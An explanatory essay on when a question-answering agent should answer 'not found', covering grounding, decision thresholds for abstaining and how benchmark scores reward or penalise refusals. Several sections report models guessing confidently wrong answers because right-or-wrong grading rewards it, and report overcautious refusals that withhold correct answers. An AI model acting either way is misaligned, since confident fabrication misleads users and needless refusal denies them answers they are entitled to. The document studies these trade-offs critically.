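# Refusal as a valid answer: what happens when a question-answering agent may say "not found"

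## What it means for an agent to answer "not found"

In agentic question answering, a language model receives a question, calls tools such as a search engine or a file reader over several steps, and then writes a final answer. A refusal here is a final answer such as "not found" or "I don't know", given for lack of evidence. Research papers often call this abstention. Developers can permit or require refusals, usually with a sentence or two in the agent's instructions. That choice can affect how many questions the agent gets right and how far anyone can trust the answers it does give.

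"Refusal" here means declining to answer because information is missing, not the better-known case of a chatbot declining to help with weapons or fraud. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) separates "should not" refusals, which withhold help on grounds such as safety, from "cannot" refusals, where the model lacks the ability or the information. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies refusals by whether the model cites its capacity (missing access, tools, knowledge or data), its developer's policy, or ethics. Mixing these kinds makes scores hard to interpret. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026), for example, groups harmful, out-of-scope and unanswerable requests under "refusal correctness". An agent that declines every dangerous request could get a respectable score on such a combined measure even if it makes up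 an answer whenever its documents have a gap.

### The agent's loop

Suppose an employee in the Lisbon office of a software company asks the company's handbook agent how many weeks of paid leave new parents get there. The agent searches for "parental leave" and gets five passages. One of them grants 16 weeks to staff on German contracts and refers everyone else to a country annex. The agent then searches for "Portugal annex leave" and gets five more passages: office hours, a travel policy, public holidays, and two about expenses. It tries "Lisbon parental leave" and gets the travel policy again. Then it writes a final answer.

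*AgentIR* (2026) formalizes this loop as a sequence of turns (τ₁, a₁, o₁, …, τ_T, a_T). At turn t, the model produces reasoning τ_t and an action a_t, both conditioned on everything that came before. If the action is a search, the search tool returns a result o_t and the loop repeats. If the action is a final answer, the loop ends, so the last turn has no result. The pattern comes from ReAct, a 2023 method for alternating a model's reasoning with its tool calls.

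Apart from any cap on the number of steps, the model's own output determines when the search stops. *OpenSaC* (2026), a paper on agents that research complex questions, lists deciding whether the evidence is sufficient as one of the agent's basic tasks, along with finding and reconciling sources. The search tool gives little help with that decision. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) point out in *Search Engines Never Say No* that today's tools return their best-ranked passages even when the index holds nothing that answers the query, "so a miss looks exactly like a hit". The Lisbon agent, for example, received a travel policy twice and never received an empty page.

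### Correct answers and grounded answers

At this point, the agent can give the German figure, "16 weeks", as its final answer. It can give a number for Portugal that the model learned in training, and that number may be right. Or it can answer "not found".

When scored against the truth, a run is correct, wrong or refused. Chandradevan and colleagues use these three classes and add a fourth for runs that end without any answer. They count an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer as a string of text, regardless of where the answer came from.

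Grounding is about exactly that. An answer is grounded if what the agent retrieved in the session supports its claims, and unsupported if not. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, illustrate the difference with two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. In one run the agent searches, opens a file and checks it. In the other it calls no retrieval tool at all. Both runs end in the same answer, word for word, so a test of correctness gives them the same mark. To tell them apart, Elkoussy and Perez extract the identifiers, file paths and numbers from the final answer a and check that each one appeared in some tool result during the run τ:

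for every e in ent(a), e is in out(τ).

The check takes little compute and needs no second model as judge, but it can pass answers that the search results don't support. In the Lisbon case, "16 weeks" would pass because the number 16 appeared in a search result, though for the wrong country.

Whether an answer is correct and whether the documents support it are separate questions. In one of Commey's illustrations, a system is asked who wrote *Romeo and Juliet* and given a document on Shakespeare's life that mentions only *Hamlet*. Its answer, "William Shakespeare", is correct but unsupported. An answer can also be grounded but wrong, either because the source is wrong or because the model misreads it. If the handbook did have a Portuguese annex, but an old one that listed 12 weeks when the company now gives 20, an agent that reported 12 would be perfectly grounded and wrong. A rule about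 sticking to the documents would not prevent this error. A longer answer can be partly grounded. In Commey's example of a reply about aspirin, the retrieved passage supports three of the four claims, so the reply scores 75% for support. The fourth claim, that aspirin helps prevent heart attacks in some patients, is true but absent from the passage.

Strict grounding is the rule that an agent may state only what it has read in the session and must otherwise refuse. The instructions in *DocAtlas* (2026), a system for answering questions about long documents, apply this rule. If the pages the agent has read lack sufficient information, its final answer must be exactly "Not answerable", and its explanation may not include a guess or answer a related question instead. A ban on outside knowledge needs to come with a way to refuse. Under a prompt in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026),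 a research agent must rely solely on the retrieved documents and use no prior knowledge, but the prescribed format has slots for an answer and a confidence score and no wording for when the documents fall short.

Strict grounding can remove correct answers as well as wrong ones, as two of Commey's examples show. When the system is told to use only the sources or else reply "I don't know based on the provided sources", it refuses the *Romeo and Juliet* question instead of answering it correctly. Commey counts this as a success, but it lowers the number of correct answers by one. In the other example, the question is whether a software product's Business plan includes single sign-on, and the retrieved text lists only shared workspaces and priority support. Without the instruction, the system says yes, drawing on outside knowledge that Commey treats as mistaken. With it, the system refuses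 and avoids the error. These are teaching examples, not measurements, so they don't show how often each outcome occurs.

### Why there may be no answer

The Lisbon search could have failed for different reasons. The handbook may contain no rule on leave in Portugal. It may contain one under "family benefits", a phrase the agent never searched for. Or the question may wrongly assume that the company pays parental leave there, when staff get it from the state instead.

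Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, measured how often such causes occur in real questions. They took 450 queries that people had typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia page on which annotators had agreed there was no answer, and searched for the answers themselves. About half of the queries (51%) were valid questions paired with the wrong page, or questions that no single paragraph could answer. Another 38% were too vague or garbled to answer. In 8% of cases, the annotators had overlooked an answer on the page. The remaining 3% had false premises, including a query about which Harry Potter film came out in 2008, a year with no such film because the studio had moved the sixth one to 2009. For the plain factual questions in the first group, about three quarters of the answers turned up on websites outside Wikipedia. "Unanswerable" therefore often meant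 unanswerable from the given page, and an agent that can run another search may find the answer.

Sometimes an agent can't find an answer because the document doesn't contain one. In *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019), legal experts reviewed 573 questions that a company's privacy policy left unanswered. Among those that were relevant and clearly put, 95.7% were about something a reader could reasonably expect such a policy to cover.

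The right response differs from case to case. If the agent missed the passage, it should search again. If the handbook has a gap, "not found" is the best answer available. If the premise is false, "not found" is true but not much use, and the employee would be better off learning about the state scheme. Some researchers build these distinctions into their systems and tests:

- *PassiveQA* (2026) describes an agent that tells the user whether the whole topic is missing from its knowledge base, or whether the topic is there but the needed fact is out of reach.
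- Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, ask models to name the defect when they refuse. Besides missing information and false premises, their list has ambiguity, contradiction, the wrong level of detail (a city's average income, from two salaries) and requests for opinion (which painting is more beautiful, from their dimensions).

During a session, an agent can't easily tell whether the collection lacks the answer or the search missed it, because in both cases the search returns passages that don't answer the question. Researchers can make sure the answer is missing by deleting the relevant passages from an index before the test, which is how Chandradevan and colleagues create what they call index holes. A developer with an ordinary document collection can't be sure which case applies.

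### Why "not found" is weaker than "does not exist"

"Not found" doesn't mean that Lisbon staff get no parental leave, though an employee may read it that way. According to *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026), missing support justifies a "no" only if the evidence is complete within its scope and that scope contains the scope of the question. In the paper's example, the question is whether any paper at a certain conference, in any track, had the phrase "calibrated retrieval" in its title. If the phrase is missing from the official index of all titles, the answer is no. If it is missing from the top 20 search results, or from a complete index of the main track alone, the answer is still unknown.

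Search results almost never meet this condition, because search is designed to return only a selection. Reading a whole file or listing a whole directory can meet it if the question is narrow enough. If the Lisbon agent had read the handbook's full table of contents, it could have reported that the handbook has no Portuguese annex, but not that Lisbon staff get no leave. The right answer in Commey's single sign-on example also depends on this condition. If the retrieved text is the plan's complete feature list, the agent should answer "no", and "I don't know" is too cautious.

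The models tested handle this badly. Min and colleagues wrote 2,500 pairs of examples in which the question and the observed facts stayed the same and only the completeness of the evidence changed. Without special instructions, Qwen3.5-9B answered "no" in 37% of the cases where the right answer was "unknown". The figure was 41% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 76% for Gemma-4-12B. Spelling out the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered these to 28%, 12% and 25%. All three are fairly small models, and stronger ones may do better. People make the same mistake. *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021) reports that annotators found 13% of the questions in one yes/no dataset unanswerable, although the original data gave every one of them a yes or a no. One question asked whether American Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, but the passage supplied with it never mentioned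 Australia.

### From reading tests to agents

Early tests of machine reading had no questions for which refusal was the right answer. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) paired each question with a paragraph that was guaranteed to contain the answer, so a program could do well by picking whichever phrase looked most related to the question. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) removed that shortcut with SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that the paragraph did not answer. Paid workers wrote these questions so that something in the text would look like an answer. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whaling and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act, and the question asks for the treaty's name. The best system they tested scored 66.3 out of 100 for overlap with the reference answers, while people scored 89.5 and a program that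 refused every question would have scored 48.9. Asai and Choi note that by January 2021 several models had passed the human score, but models still trailed people on the Google queries, about half of which had no answer on the page supplied.

In all of these tests the text was fixed, so whether a question had an answer depended only on the question and the text. Retrieval systems search for the text, so the answer also depends on what the search returns. *SiriusHelper* (2026) describes the move to agents as a change from single-turn retrieval to an active loop, in which the agent repeats its searches until it has enough evidence. The material now depends on which queries the agent ran and when it stopped, and a "not found" may result from a poor search as easily as from a gap in the documents.

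If a developer allows an agent that always answers to reply "not found", some of its wrong answers will become refusals, as intended. Some right answers from memory may become refusals too, and so may some answers that the documents would have supported. The agent could also stop searching sooner because it is allowed to refuse. To decide whether to allow refusals, the developer first needs to know how many wrong answers are prevented and how many correct answers, if any, are lost. The decision then depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

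## When a refusal is better than an answer: the theory

Say a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. The error cost c expresses how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − c(1 − p).

A refusal earns 0, so answering pays only if this quantity is positive, which means

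p > c/(1 + c).

If wrong answers carry no penalty (c = 0), the threshold is 0 and any guess with some chance of being right beats a refusal. At c = 1, a wrong answer cancels a right one, so the agent should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong. At c = 9, it needs to be more than 90% sure. Suppose the Lisbon agent's remembered figure for Portuguese parental leave has a 70% chance of being right. Answering with that figure scores an average of 0.7 points at c = 0, 0.4 at c = 1, and −2 at c = 9.

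The rule is much older than language models. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow studied machines that sort patterns into classes but may reject a pattern instead of classifying it. The best policy is to reject a pattern whenever the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold. The relative harm of errors and rejections determines the threshold. Researchers still call this the reject option.

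### Which answers to give up

Developers rarely know p for a single answer, but they may have a rough stand-in, such as how often repeated runs of the agent agree. That is enough to rank the answers and refuse those below a cut-off. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener (2010) analysed this method, called selective prediction, in terms of coverage and risk. Coverage is the share of questions that get an answer, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, or 1 minus precision. Plotting the two values for every cut-off gives the risk–coverage curve. At full coverage, risk is the agent's ordinary error rate. If correct answers tend to rank above wrong ones, risk falls as coverage shrinks.

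In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin give an example from a contest on misquoted Qur'anic verses and hadiths, in which every competing system had to label every passage. They collected seven sets of model outputs and refused to label a passage when the outputs disagreed too much. On the development data, precision passed the leaderboard's reference score once they refused 14% of passages, and it reached 94% when they refused 44%. With 44% refused, out of 100 passages, about 53 get a correct label, 3 get a wrong one and 44 get none. A system that labelled all 100 and got 60 right would give more correct labels, but also 40 wrong ones.

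Whether refusing helps depends on how well the ranking separates right answers from wrong ones. If an agent that gets 80 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong refuses 20 questions at random, it loses about 16 correct answers and removes about 4 wrong ones, so its precision stays at about 80%. Dividing the correct answers lost by the wrong answers removed gives the break-even value of c, the penalty for a wrong answer. Refusing raises the score only when c is above this value, which here is 4. At c = 4 the original agent scores 80 − 4 × 20 = 0 points, so random refusals raise the score only when refusing every question would also raise it. If the 20 refused answers are half right and half wrong, the break-even penalty drops to 1 and precision rises to 87.5%.

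The same decision rule applies to a batch of answers. If a share q of the refused answers would have been right, the break-even penalty for a wrong answer is q/(1 − q), which is below c exactly when q is below c/(1 + c). Refusing the batch is then better on average, but some of its answers may still be worth giving, so a developer who can rank answers more finely should do so.

### Why refusals alone can't raise correctness

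Suppose an agent answers 100 questions, and someone then replaces some of the answers with "not found". Replacing a wrong answer leaves the number of correct answers unchanged, and replacing a right one lowers it by one. So when the answers are fixed, refusals can't raise correctness, even if they replace only wrong answers. They can still raise precision, as well as the score on a test that gives credit for refusing unanswerable questions.

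Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ran something close to this thought experiment. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that come without documents, and four leading models of the time. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood; otherwise the model refused. The comparison was the average of the same two answers with no check. The paper reports correctness and a score with c = 1, and subtracting the second from the first gives the wrong-answer rate:

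| Model | Correct, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | about 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | about 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | about 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | about 0.3 |

Correctness fell for all four models, as it had to, aside from chance differences between the two drafts, but wrong answers fell by much more. If a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a right one does good, the trade is worthwhile for three of the models. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gain and loss are about equal when a wrong answer does exactly half as much harm.

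In another condition, the researchers told the models always to give their best guess and had them pick the better of their two drafts. Each model's correctness rose by one or two points compared with a single draft under the same instruction, and this gain came from choosing different answers.

So when permission to refuse raises the number of correct answers in an experiment, the agent must have done something else differently, or the difference is noise between runs. Chow's machine could only classify or reject, but an agent can also search again. Suppose the Lisbon agent's best guess has a 40% chance of being right and c = 1. Guessing loses 0.2 points on average and refusing earns 0. If one more search has a 30% chance of finding the country annex, then searching, answering if the annex appears and refusing if it doesn't earns about 0.3 points on average, minus any penalty for the extra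 search. We can't tell from this arithmetic whether an instruction that makes guessing less attractive would lead the agent to search again or to say "not found" early, which would reduce the number of correct answers.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Models often guess even when refusing would be the better choice. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the tests that developers use to compare models. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

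Part of their explanation concerns the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. A fact with no pattern behind it, such as a birthday, is hard to learn from a single mention. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model at this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text has no errors. Later training could teach the model to refuse such questions. They offer their argument about grading to explain why this only partly happens.

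Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know" (the case c = 0). Guessing is then optimal because there are finitely many plausible answers and at least one is right, so some answer has a positive chance of scoring, while a refusal has none. A model that guesses when unsure will rank higher on every such test than an otherwise identical model that refuses. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for a refusal. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Even there, a refusal could earn a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair reply containing factual errors could earn a 5 or 6. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and extends it to the reward models used in training, which may favour long and confident replies.

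Two of OpenAI's own models show how ranking by correctness can mislead. On SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues report in the 2026 paper, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong and refused 2.6%, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and refused 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher by correctness, but if a correct answer earns 1 point and a refusal 0, GPT-5-mini scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 4.6/56.0, or about 0.08. A user would have to regard a wrong answer as almost harmless to prefer o4-mini. When told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so the original gap did not reflect a difference in knowledge. Guessing raised GPT-5-mini's correctness by 5.8 points, but it eliminated nearly all its refusals and added 55.9 points of wrong answers, almost ten errors for each extra correct answer.

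Their remedy is to state the penalty in the question. Under the instructions, the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a target t, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. When the penalty c is t/(1 − t), the threshold for answering, c/(1 + c), equals t. Targets of 0.5 and 0.9 give penalties of 1 and 9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3, the figure in the 2026 version.) A reward for refusing can create the same incentive. If a refusal earns 0.75 points and an error earns 0, the model should guess only when it is more than 75% sure.

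Penalising errors is an old idea, used in several national exams, but telling the model the penalty is new. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores better when it is harsh and a bold model scores better when it is mild, so no model is best in general. If the penalty is stated, a single model can be best at every value of t by refusing more as t rises. The 2025 paper calls this behavioural calibration. A tester can check it by asking the same questions at several values of t, without asking the model for a probability.

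Some objections have fairly good answers. Some questions have no available answer at any level of skill, as OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* points out, so the problem may not fade as models improve. Search tools reduce errors but don't remove the incentive to guess. When the Lisbon agent's third query fails, a right-or-wrong test still rewards guessing. Separate tests for made-up answers already exist, but Kalai and colleagues reply that a few of them have little influence beside the many headline tests that reward guessing.

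The objection that models don't know how sure they should be is harder to answer. Stating a penalty of 1 improved all four models' scores at that penalty, with the largest gain for Grok 4, from 0.02 to 0.22 points per question. But at penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero without the consistency check, so refusing every question would have scored higher. The models refused more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Stating a target can't work if a model's estimate of its own confidence is that inaccurate.

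Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a penalty, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use. That matters less for a company's document agent, since the developer can put a penalty in the instructions. The historical claim, that grading is why models still guess, has weaker support than the mathematics. The experiment shows which model a scoreboard would favour, but not that developers reject cautious models because of their scores. Despite the incentive to guess, OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which refused 63% of SimpleQA questions. Grading probably does encourage guessing, but it clearly isn't the only influence.

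### Refusing when memory is probably right

Strict grounding rules out answers from memory, even those that are probably correct. At c = 1 and p = 0.9, refusing to give such an answer looks like a mistake. Defenders of strict grounding mostly argue that c is higher, or p lower, than it seems.

A wrong answer does more harm when the reader can't check it. Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, describes a sales manager who asks which store sold the most of some product last week. A language model writes the database query, and the manager sees only the resulting sentence. If the model adds up the wrong column, the wrong figure looks just like a right one. Wu imagines a system that is right 85% of the time and can't indicate which answers are right. By the decision rule, such a system should therefore answer everything if c is below about 5.7 and nothing if c is above it. An analyst who reads the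 query before using the figure catches some of the errors, so c is lower for the analyst than for the manager.

Memory also goes out of date. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, gives the example of a user asking for the population of Paraguay (OpenAI, 2025). In the approved reply, the model searches the web and finds about 6.97 million. In the disapproved one, it gives 6,109,644, from the 2022 census. The model may have learned the census figure correctly, in which case its confidence reflects what it read in training, not what is true today. The same problem affects an agent that remembers how a software library worked before the latest release. A company handbook adds another difficulty, because even a correct memory of Portuguese law may not tell an employee what the company grants.

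An agent's output often becomes the input to another step, and a guess of "16 weeks" arrives there with no sign that it is a guess. If a task needs five such facts, each independently 90% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is about 59%. "Not found" at least makes it clear to the next step that something is missing. Wu considers the danger greater when an agent acts on the value, since someone can correct a wrong figure later but the action has already happened.

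Wu's solution avoids confidence estimates. A language model may interpret the question and phrase the reply, but a fixed program matches the question against a list of types it can handle and, once the user has confirmed the question, computes the value. The system refuses anything outside the list. Wu calls this structural abstention, as opposed to statistical abstention, where a system produces an answer and then estimates whether to trust it. Strict grounding has some of the same appeal, because whether a passage the agent has read states the answer is a question about text, not about the model's certainty. But an agent that is merely instructed to follow this rule still relies on the model to judge whether the passage supports the answer, and the model can misjudge that. Wu's design doesn't rely on the model for that judgement, but it can answer fewer questions. Wu describes two years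 of use in a company but gives no performance figures, so it remains unknown how well this trade-off worked.

### The case for answering anyway

The obvious drawback of the rule is that it withholds some true answers. The Model Spec gives two examples involving MD5 hashes, which are 32-character strings that a standard program computes from a text. The assistant may give the hash of "hello" from memory, because it appears in many programming tutorials, but if asked for the hash of "gremlin", it should admit that it isn't sure and recommend a tool. A strictly grounded agent that hadn't read either hash in the session would refuse to give both. Refusing has no benefit for "hello", because the hash never changes and the user can check it in seconds.

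An agent can also answer with a warning: "The handbook doesn't cover Portugal; from general knowledge, I think it's this many weeks." Suppose that a confident answer earns 1 if right and loses 9 if wrong, while a hedged one earns 0.8 if right and loses only 1 if wrong, because the employee checks before relying on it. (These values are invented.) Then the best policy is to answer confidently when the agent's chance of being right is above about 98%, hedge between 56% and 98%, and refuse below 56%. Without the option to hedge, the agent would have to refuse everything below 90%, and hedging lets it give most of the answers that strict grounding would withhold.

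A warning reduces the harm of a wrong answer only if the reader heeds it. If the employee skips the warning and books the leave, a hedged error does as much harm as a confident one, and the threshold returns to about 90%. Kalai and colleagues similarly suggest that withholding a doubtful answer may be better for users who disregard low-confidence warnings. The same applies to a program that extracts the number and drops the sentence around it. The choice between a labelled answer and "not found" therefore depends less on the model than on who or what reads the output. A labelled answer is usually better for a person who will look at the label, while strict refusal makes more sense when the output feeds an automated step.

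The rule also requires two numbers that nobody has. The models are overconfident, so p is unreliable. The value of c varies from question to question, even within one product. In the 2026 paper's comparison, a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. Kalai and colleagues considered setting penalties by real-world harm and judged it impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

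The break-even cost avoids part of this problem. A developer who runs the same questions with and without refusals can count the correct answers lost and the wrong answers removed, without estimating p. The developer then only needs to know whether c is above or below the ratio of the two counts. The ratio for the switch from o4-mini to GPT-5-mini is 0.08, so almost any view of the harm leads to the same verdict. When the ratio is near 1, reasonable people will disagree. But the ratio is an average, so a policy can pass this test while being right for elevators and wrong for acronyms.

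### How developers rank the outcomes

AI companies publish their own views on this trade. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec ranks the outcomes from best to worst:

confident right answer > hedged right answer > no answer > hedged wrong answer > confident wrong answer.

The invented points in the leave example follow this ranking, but so would any points with c greater than 0. A confident wrong answer could lose a tenth of a point or a hundred points, so the threshold for answering could be 9% or 99%. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, call the company's ranking "vague" for this reason.

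The examples in the Spec set a stricter standard than the ranking. On a hard competition math problem, trying several approaches and then admitting failure is a minor issue, but replying "This question is too hard for me" or giving a confident wrong solution is a violation. When a user shows a blurry photo of a pill bottle, the assistant should explain that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the medication. Replying "I can't answer that" or guessing ibuprofen is a violation. Under the Spec, the assistant should also try to fill gaps from context or trusted outside sources, such as file searches, before turning to the user. On this view, a refusal is acceptable once the agent has made an effort, and it should include a next step where there is one.

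According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 18, 2026 revision of the Model Spec added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The notes describe the Spec as a statement of intended behaviour, so it is not evidence of what the models do.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models asks for "high standards of honesty". *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a passage giving as a reason that people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them as those systems grow more capable and influential. The qualities listed in the passage include being calibrated, meaning that confidence should match the chance of being right. Another line, quoted in a set of notes titled *Claude’s Constitution*, treats excessive caution as just as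 real a risk as harm or dishonesty. A false refusal is therefore also a failure in Anthropic's terms, though these passages don't specify how heavily to weigh it against a wrong answer.

Developers who build on these models can, in principle, set that rate themselves. OpenAI classes its advice on expressing uncertainty as a guideline, the lowest of its five levels of authority, and a developer's instructions rank above it. A company can therefore require its handbook agent to answer "not found" unless it has read the answer, even when the model would probably have answered correctly from memory.

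## How tests score refusals

If a company makes its handbook agent answer "not found", its verdict on whether the change helped can depend on which score it uses. Every score has an implied threshold for answering, even if its designers never stated one. If the agent instead answers a question it had refused, with probability p of being right, the threshold is the value p must exceed for the score to rise on average. C, W and R are the numbers of questions an agent gets right, gets wrong and refuses, and N is their total. Lower-case c is still the error cost.

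Plain accuracy, C/N, is the case c = 0, so its threshold is 0. Researchers have proposed several replacements that have similar names, such as "truthfulness" and "reliability", but different thresholds.

### Subtracting points for wrong answers

The simplest replacement sets c = 1. *CRAG* (2024), a test of 4,409 questions for systems that retrieve web pages before they answer, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. *CRAG* calls the average score, (C − W)/N, truthfulness. With c = 1, the decision rule gives a threshold of 50%.

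This score can reverse the ranking that accuracy gives. Without any retrieved material, GPT-4 Turbo got 33.5% of the questions right and 13.5% wrong, and refused the rest. With 50 web pages per question and access to a database of facts, it got 43.6% right and 30.1% wrong. With retrieval, accuracy rose by ten points, but truthfulness fell from 20.0% to 13.4%. The paper attributes the extra errors to irrelevant search results.

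When people grade the answers, *CRAG* adds a category for useful answers with minor errors, which earn half a point. ChatGPT Plus gave more perfect answers than Meta's rival product, Meta SG (59.8% against 52.5%), but also more wrong ones (25.0% against 16.0%), and their scores were almost equal, at 41.5% and 41.4%. If answers with minor errors had earned full credit, as they do in the automatic version of the score, ChatGPT Plus would have led by about two points.

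A score can also give refusals a value of their own. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, define truthfulness as

w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × refusal rate − w₃ × wrong-answer rate.

Answering then has a higher expected score than refusing if p, the probability of being correct, exceeds (w₂ + w₃)/(w₁ + w₃). By default the weights are 1, 0 and 1, which gives the *CRAG* score. The researchers also recalculated their results with w₂, the score for a refusal, at −0.5 and 0.5, which moves the threshold to 25% and 75%. Their own method came first each time, but the gaps between the lower-ranked methods changed. At −0.5, an ordinary model scored 1.5 and a version fine-tuned on correct answers scored 1.4. At 0.5, the ordinary model scored 9.2, while the fine-tuned one still scored 1.4 because it never refused.

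Other tests let the user choose the penalty c. In *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) studied models that answer questions about images, for instance for blind users who can't check the answer. Their "effective reliability" score gives 0 for a refusal and −c for a wrong answer. They set c to 1, 10 and 100, so the thresholds are 50%, 91% and 99%. For each c, they picked the confidence cut-off that scored best on a separate set of questions, so that each model's refusal policy suited the penalty.

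A model reaches its maximum effective reliability by refusing exactly the questions it would have got wrong. Its score then equals its plain accuracy at every value of the penalty c, and the distance below that maximum shows how many points it loses by choosing its refusals poorly. The penalty applies only to completely wrong answers. Ten people answered each question, and an answer that matches just one of them earns about 0.3 points and no penalty.

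Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024), in *TrustSQL*, apply a similar penalty to systems that turn questions into database queries, with one important addition: refusing a question that the database can't answer earns a full point. If u is the chance that the question is unanswerable, refusing is worth u on average, and answering pays only if

p > (c + u)/(1 + c).

At c = 0, the system should answer if its answer is more likely to be right than the question is to be unanswerable. Lee and colleagues also use c = 10 and c = N, where N is the number of questions. At c = N, a single mistake makes the total negative even if everything else is right. On their 952 questions about flights, the system should then answer only if it is at least about 99.9% likely to be right.

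The prompts in these tests may not state which confidence threshold applies. Those in *CRAG* encourage "I don't know" when confidence is low, but don't define "low". Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, which would fix this.

### Scores built from precision

Some researchers avoid choosing c by combining accuracy with precision. The choice of c is still there, though it is harder to see.

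Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, propose RA-F1, short for reliability-aware F1. It is the harmonic mean of precision, C/(C + W), and accuracy, C/N:

RA-F1 = 2 / ((C + W)/C + N/C) = 2C / (2C + 2W + R).

Call the denominator D. Answering one refused question adds p to C on average. It adds exactly 1 to D whether the answer is right or wrong, because R loses one and either C or W, which both count double, gains one. The score rises if

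(2C + 2p)/(D + 1) > 2C/D,

which simplifies to p > C/D. That is half the current score.

The score can't exceed 1, so the threshold can't exceed 50%. For an agent with a score of F, the implied penalty c for a wrong answer is F/(2 − F), which is at most 1. RA-F1 therefore can't reflect the view that a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, which is the usual reason for wanting refusals. It also sets a lower threshold for weaker agents. An agent that scores 0.8 should withhold answers that are less than 40% likely to be right, while one that scores 0.4 should give any answer above 20%. This is hard to justify, because a wrong answer about leave entitlement does an employee the same harm whatever the agent's record on other questions.

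RA-F1 can stay almost the same even when an agent gives far fewer wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues trained search agents with different rewards for refusing. One agent got 55.2% of questions right and refused 1.2%, and another got 43.8% right and refused 42.1%. The second agent answered 14.1% of questions wrongly, against 43.6% for the first, yet its RA-F1 was 0.550, against 0.556. It lost 11.4 points of correct answers and removed 29.5 points of wrong ones, a ratio of 0.39. An RA-F1 of 0.556 happens to imply a penalty (c) of 0.39 per wrong answer as well, so the gain and the loss cancel. At c = 1, the second agent scores 29.7 points per 100 questions and the first scores 11.6.

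Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, use a "reliability" score from earlier work. If ρ is the refusal rate, R/N, the score is

(1 − ρ) × precision + ρ × accuracy.

They describe it as a sliding mixture: precision matters most for an agent that rarely refuses, and accuracy for one that refuses a lot, which penalises lazy refusals. But the share of questions answered, times the share of those answers that are right, is simply accuracy. The first term equals accuracy, precision disappears, and the score becomes

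accuracy × (1 + ρ).

Suppose an agent answers a question it would otherwise have refused, and its answer has probability p of being correct. On a test of N questions, this raises accuracy by p/N on average and lowers the refusal rate ρ by 1/N. Unless the test is very small, the score therefore rises on average if p > accuracy/(1 + ρ).

For an agent that never refuses, the threshold is its own accuracy, so it gains by withdrawing any answer less likely to be right than its average one. An agent that is right 90% of the time would score higher by refusing when it is 85% sure, while an agent that is right 30% of the time would score higher by answering when it is 35% sure. RA-F1 has a milder form of this oddity. The threshold falls as refusals accumulate, which discourages lazy refusing, as Liu and colleagues intended.

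In a preliminary test on 80 questions, Liu and colleagues compared a small Qwen model with a version that other researchers had trained to search. Based on their percentages, the original got about 33 right and 32 wrong and refused 15, while the trained version got about 41 right and 36 wrong and refused 3. They present this as a loss because the trained model hardly ever refuses, but their own score rises from 0.49 to 0.53. The original would be preferable if a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a right one does good.

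### The hallucination rate

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The test has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, and the models get no documents or tools. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the *CRAG* score rescaled to run from −100 to 100, so its threshold is also 50%. Answers that are accurate but at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" for 24.8, score 0.

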